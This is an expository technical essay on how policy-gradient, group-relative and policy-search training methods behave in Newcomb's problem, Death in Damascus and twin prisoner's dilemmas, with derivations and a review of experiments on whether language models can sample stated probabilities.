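Chen and Huang (2025) observe in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that all earlier work in this field aimed at stable policies, even though a stable policy can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount. In Newcomb's problem that amount is $999,000.

Recent experiments with Newcomb-like problems have mostly used predictions that depend on the agent's probabilities, as a separate sample from its policy does. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* grades a language model's choices against other samples from the same model, though it trains the model with a policy gradient. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the predictor reads the agent's policy,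 and the boxes hold $10 and $1. In results averaged over 1,000 games at each setting, the agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. But this agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, and it compared whole policies. An action-value learner in the same game would find two-boxing $1 better at every level of accuracy.

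## What policy-gradient training and search over whole policies produce

An action-value learner improves its estimates and derives its policy from them. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, by changing its parameters in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. Developers commonly use them to train language models on rewards. In their usual form, these methods don't account for the policy's effect on the prediction, even though they adjust the policy itself.

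### One term for the agent and one for the copy

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of one-boxing through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then p rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The expected payoff under a separate draw is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so its gradient with respect to θ is 999,000p(1 − p). This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so an agent that followed it would learn to one-box.

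The agent doesn't have this formula, so it has to estimate the gradient from the games it plays. The standard method, REINFORCE, multiplies each reward by the action's score, which is the rate at which the logarithm of that action's probability changes with θ. The score is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing, so a large reward raises θ after one-boxing and lowers it after two-boxing. If rewards depend only on the action, the products of reward and score equal the gradient on average.

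Under a separate draw, however, the reward depends on two actions that both come from the policy. Let R(a, b) be the payoff when the real agent takes action a and the copy takes action b. The probability of this combination is the product of the two actions' probabilities, so by the product rule the gradient is the average of

R(a, b) × (score of a) + R(a, b) × (score of b).

In Newcomb's problem the first term averages −1,000p(1 − p), because the real agent only gives up the clear box when it one-boxes. The second averages +1,000,000p(1 − p), because the opaque box is filled when the copy one-boxes. REINFORCE computes only the first term, so θ falls and the agent learns to two-box.

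The table below shows the two calculations at p = 1/2. Each row first subtracts the average payoff of $500,500, which reduces noise without changing the average update.

| The real agent | The copy | Payoff minus average | Push from the real action | Push from both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | 499,500 | 249,750 | 499,500 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | −500,500 | −250,250 | 0 |
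| Two-boxes | One-boxes | 500,500 | −250,250 | 0 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | −499,500 | 249,750 | 499,500 |

The pushes from the real action nearly cancel, averaging −250, and it takes about a million games for the typical error in that average to shrink to 250. When the copy's action is included too, the average is 249,750 and no game pushes the wrong way. But this requires the trainer to know what the copy did, which usually only a developer who runs the predictor can easily find out.

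The two terms correspond to the two effects that a causal reasoner weighs when she thinks she may be the copy. The reasoner that Cooper and colleagues describe can endorse the optimal policy because she counts both effects.

When the agent and the predictor's copy of it share a seed, one random choice determines both the action and the prediction, so one-boxing always earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing always earns $1,000. Plain REINFORCE therefore gives the full gradient of 999,000p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing, and the agent learns to one-box. If the copy has the agent's random numbers in a fraction m of games, the REINFORCE gradient is (1,000,000m − 1,000)p(1 − p). It favors one-boxing when m is above 0.001, the same threshold as for an action-value learner.

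### When leaving out the copy does little harm

For any problem with two actions, the real agent's term minus the copy's term is p(1 − p)(b − c), where b is the payoff for taking the first action when the predictor expected the second, and c is the payoff for the reverse. In Newcomb's problem b is $0 and c is $1,001,000, so the terms are very different. If b equals c, the terms are equal, so leaving one out halves the gradient without changing its direction, and doubling the learning rate compensates.

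The Damascus problems have this symmetry, because an escape is worth 10 in either city. In the asymmetric version, where q is the probability of going to Aleppo, the full gradient is (20 − 30q)q(1 − q) and REINFORCE gives (10 − 15q)q(1 − q). Both are positive below q = 2/3 and negative above it, so REINFORCE with small steps approaches the best mixture, which an epsilon-greedy learner could not do.

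The coordination game is symmetric too, but there even following the full gradient can produce the worse policy. An agent that starts below p = 1/3 learns to always take the second action, which earns 1, although always taking the first would earn 2. Gradient methods can get stuck at a local maximum like this one when reaching a higher maximum would mean passing through policies with lower expected reward.

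In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the omission reverses the result. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If p is the probability of cooperating, the REINFORCE gradient is −(1 + p)p(1 − p), so the agent learns to defect, whereas the full gradient is (3 − 2p)p(1 − p), so the agent learns to cooperate.

The same method works for other response functions. If the opaque box is full with probability F(p), the real agent's term in Newcomb's problem is still −1,000p(1 − p), and the term for the predictor's response is 1,000,000F′(p)p(1 − p), where F′ is the slope of F. If the box is filled only when four copies of the agent all one-box, then F(p) = p⁴, and the predictor's term outweighs the agent's only when p is above about 0.063. An agent that starts below that learns to two-box even if its training includes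 every term.

A cutoff is worse. If the box is full whenever p is above 1/2, the slope of F is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the full gradient equals the one REINFORCE estimates everywhere else. An agent that starts at p = 0.9 gains a little from the clear box with each step down, until p passes 1/2 and the agent loses the million. It then keeps lowering p, because the gradient is the same on both sides of the jump.

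### Environments that change with the policy

Rewards might depend on a policy even without a predictor. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose loan approvals change the population's wealth, and therefore the credit scores of later applicants. Performative reinforcement learning is the study of learning in such environments. Its central distinction, introduced earlier, is between stable policies, which are best in the environment they bring about, and optimal policies.

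*Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which the stable policy does not get the highest average reward. An agent takes action A with probability p and action B otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εp for A and 1/2 + εp for B, where ε is a small positive number. B is better whenever p is above zero, so the stable policy always takes B and gets a reward of 1/2. But taking A some of the time raises the reward for B. The average reward is 1/2 + εp(1 − 2p), which is highest at p = 1/4.

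The two-term gradient explains the gap. Apart from the common factor p(1 − p), the term for the action is −2εp and the term for the environment's response is ε(1 − 2p). Their sum is zero at p = 1/4, but the first term alone pushes p to zero. Without the second term, the agent loses ε/8 per choice.

Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study several agents that each follow an ordinary policy gradient, and prove that at least one policy reached during training is close to a stable equilibrium. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the usual assumption that the environment responds smoothly. The learner may draw a different policy for each episode, and the environment responds to the one drawn. Mandal then asks whether a fixed alternative policy would have earned more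 on average in those same environments, so the alternative "does not receive its own performative effect."

This helps where no single policy is stable. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Then the man always has a reason to change his policy. But if he goes to Aleppo with probability 0.51 in half of all episodes and 0.49 in the other half, he earns 4.9 on average. Always choosing one city would have earned 5 if Death's choices had stayed the same. He can make this difference as small as he likes by using probabilities closer to 1/2.

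In Newcomb's problem, the same test always selects two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes in a fraction p of games would have earned an average of $1,000p more per game by always two-boxing with the same boxes. Only a policy of never one-boxing leaves nothing to gain, so an agent guaranteed to reach a stable policy is guaranteed to end up with $1,000.

### Methods that include the response

Basu and colleagues derive a gradient for the optimal policy instead. It has the usual term for the agent's actions, a term for how the policy changes rewards, and a term for how the policy changes what happens next. In a problem with a single choice, nothing happens next, so the last term is zero. In Newcomb's problem, the reward term is 1,000,000p(1 − p), the same as the copy's term.

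In 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each on a small grid world, the method's average return rose from around 0 to about 18. A retraining method that aims for stability settled almost at once, and its return stayed near 0. The theory is weaker than this result, since the proof allows an error about as large as the biggest total reward a policy could earn. The method also needs to know, or to model, how rewards and transitions change with the policy's parameters.

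Chen and Huang avoid that requirement by measuring the response. Their algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then evaluates each version in the environment it produces. At p = 0.5 in Newcomb's problem, it might compare p = 0.6, which earns $600,400, with p = 0.4, which earns $400,600. Dividing the $199,800 difference by the 0.2 between the two policies gives the correct slope, 999,000. The algorithm needs no information about the copy, but each version must run long enough for the predictor to respond to it. Halving the permitted error takes roughly sixteen times as many evaluations.

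Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches the optimal policy when a bonus for randomness is strong enough compared with the environment's response. Here, the optimal policy is the one that maximizes reward plus the bonus. With a bonus strength of $1,000,000, about the size of the predictor's effect, the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem would one-box only 73 percent of the time.

The proof also assumes a smooth response, but comparing policies that are some distance apart can help even when the response has a cutoff. An agent at p = 0.54 that tests changes of 0.05 in each direction compares 0.59 with 0.49, finds that the lower policy loses the million, and moves up. It ends up near 0.55, where it earns about $1,000,450.

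### Comparing several answers to one prompt

Developers often train a language model by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely.

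The effect in Newcomb's problem depends on which answers share a box. What follows is a derivation from the update rule, not an experimental result. Suppose that six of eight answers one-box and two take both boxes:

| Prediction | One-boxing answers earn | Two-boxing answers earn | One-boxing relative to average | Two-boxing relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full box for all eight | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$250 | +$750 |
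| One empty box for all eight | $0 | $1,000 | −$250 | +$750 |
| A shared-seed prediction for each answer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | +$249,750 | −$749,250 |

When all the answers face the same box, its contents cancel out and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. When each answer has its own shared-seed prediction, one-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the difference, so one cent in the clear box would push the model toward two-boxing as strongly as $1,000 does. The one-boxing answers get −0.58 in the first two rows and +0.58 in the third, while the two-boxing answers get +1.73 and −1.73.

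Having all the answers in a group share a box also removes the noise that slowed REINFORCE. Every group that contains both choices pushes the model toward two-boxing, so it can learn to two-box in far fewer than a million games. If each answer instead has its own separately drawn prediction, the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing is tiny compared with the payoff spread of about $500,000 at p = 1/2, so the direction of most updates is random.

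A developer might save computation by using the other answers in the group as the copies. Suppose each answer's box holds $1,000,000 times the share of the other seven answers that one-box. A one-boxing answer receives $714,286, since five of the other seven one-box. A two-boxing answer receives $857,143 from its box and also gets the $1,000. The comparison now favors two-boxing by $143,857, because an answer that one-boxes adds money to every box except its own. Comparing group totals instead would favor one-boxing, since each additional one-boxing answer raises its group's total by $999,000.

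Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort a policy that ought to mix. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, suppose Death is in the same city for every answer in a group. Without the division, going to Aleppo gains 10 when Death is in Damascus and loses 5 when Death is in Aleppo, and these balance at the optimal q = 2/3. With the division, the gain and the loss count equally, so the model settles at q = 1/2 and earns 6.25 instead of 6.67.

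The closest experiment is *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, in which a language model plays against a copy of itself that chooses independently. The training made the model favor causal decision theory more. This fits the derivation, since crediting only the real action leads to defection, which causal decision theory also recommends. But the finding is about which theory the model favors, and according to the post, the size of the effect still needs to be measured in more realistic settings.

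### Asking a language model to mix

Where the best policy is a mixture, a developer could skip the training and tell the model what probabilities to use. Foster (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Mix?* with six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each prompt asked the model to pick one of two letters, using a stated probability between 1 and 99 percent.

The models did badly. When they reasoned before answering and the two probabilities were unequal, four of the six always chose the likelier letter, and the other two almost always did. A model that did this in the Damascus problem would respond to "go to Aleppo with probability 2/3" by always going there, and against a separate draw it would earn 5 instead of 6.67.

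Showing the models their previous choices replaced one pattern with another. When asked ten times in a row to choose between two letters with even odds, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. This matched the requested odds overall, but anyone who saw the first nine choices could predict the tenth.

Giving the models a tool that returned random numbers cut the average gap between their frequencies and the requested probabilities from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. If a predictor runs a copy of the model with the same sampling seed, but the copy makes its own call to the tool, the copy gets a different number and the prediction becomes a separate draw.

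Models with access to the tool did not always use it. In a matching game where the equilibrium strategy was to choose each action with equal probability, Foster raised the prize for one action without changing that strategy. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7 percent of its decisions in these versions of the game, and still mostly chose the action with the larger prize. In one reply written without the tool, it worked out that it should flip a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose the action with the larger prize.

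Other work also finds that models can describe a probability distribution better than they can sample from it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, review evidence that a model told a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time can repeat that figure but samples its answers with probabilities that don't match. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) uses this difference by having the model accept or reject proposed samples, which models do better than producing samples themselves. This brings the frequencies closer to the target.

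These experiments test whether models can mix when instructed to, not whether training can make them mix. A gradient step changes answer frequencies directly, so the model doesn't have to intend any particular frequency.

### Penalties on the policy's probabilities

In asymmetric Death in Damascus, if the trainer subtracts a mixing penalty of Lq(1 − q) from the reward whichever city the man chose, the penalty lowers his average reward but has no average effect on REINFORCE's updates. Going to Aleppo has a score of 1 − q and happens with probability q, while staying has a score of −q and happens with probability 1 − q, so the average score is zero. Multiplying the score by a penalty that is the same for both actions still gives an average of zero. In a group comparison, the penalty cancels even within single updates, because it lowers every reward and the group's average by the same amount.

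Two fines can cost the man the same on average but affect REINFORCE differently. If Death fines him whenever he and his copy choose different cities, the fine depends on his action, and REINFORCE captures half of the fine's gradient. REINFORCE captures none of it if Death instead runs two copies and fines him whenever the copies choose different cities, because his own action doesn't affect the fine.

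The fix is to put the penalty in the training objective and differentiate it directly. This adds the term −L(1 − 2q)q(1 − q) to the gradient, and the trainer can compute that term from the policy's probabilities alone.

The new term has to be weighted correctly, though. At L = 5, the best policy goes to Aleppo 3/4 of the time. REINFORCE supplies only half of the gradient for the payoffs, which is harmless without the penalty, but the direct term supplies all of the gradient for the penalty. Their sum is (5 − 5q)q(1 − q), which pushes the man toward always going to Aleppo. Doubling the REINFORCE term changes the sum to (15 − 20q)q(1 − q), which is zero at q = 3/4.

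A bonus for randomness can work without a direct term if the trainer gives each action its own bonus. This bonus is usually proportional to the negative logarithm of the action's probability, so rarer actions get more. Giving every action the average of these bonuses would add the same reward on average but would have no effect on REINFORCE.

This repair does not work for Nozick's penalty, which applies whenever p is less than 1. The formula for p in terms of θ never gives exactly 1, so every gradient method described here teaches the agent to two-box.

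### Comparing whole policies

An agent can choose a policy without gradients by listing several, working out what each would earn, and picking the best. This method solves Newcomb's problem even under Nozick's rule if the list includes p = 1. It also works with a cutoff at 1/2, where the best policy on a list in steps of 0.1 is p = 0.6, which earns $1,000,400 on average.

Aryal and co-authors built such an agent for *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesian agents can hold several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and they judge each policy by its worst result under any of them. In the Newcomb experiment, with $10 and $1 in the boxes and the straight-line response described earlier for a predictor with accuracy α, a policy earns

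10[(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The coefficient of p is positive when α is above 0.55, which is why the agent switched to one-boxing there. At exactly 0.55 every policy earns $5.50, which is less than the $6 that two-boxing earns against a predictor who guesses at random. The agent therefore earns less as the predictor's accuracy rises from chance to 0.55.

The agent had a correct model of the predictor from the start, so it did not need to consider a worst case. Aryal and co-authors note that "there is nothing to be learned" here. The experiment confirms that an agent with such a model picks the optimal policy when it chooses among policies rather than actions. They report that the same approach behaves optimally in both Damascus problems and the coordination game.

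An agent without that information could still compare policies by following p = 0.9 for one block of games and p = 1 for another, then keeping the one with the higher average payoff. The two policies differ by $99,900 a game, and after nine or ten games at p = 0.9, the typical error in that policy's average payoff falls to about that size. Comparing the two actions at p = 1/2 took about a million games and gave the wrong answer.

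Trying every policy works only in small problems. With ten situations and eleven possible probabilities in each, there are about 26 billion policies. A language model has far too many parameters for its trainers to try every policy, so they can compare only a few versions at a time, and each must run long enough for the predictor to respond to it.
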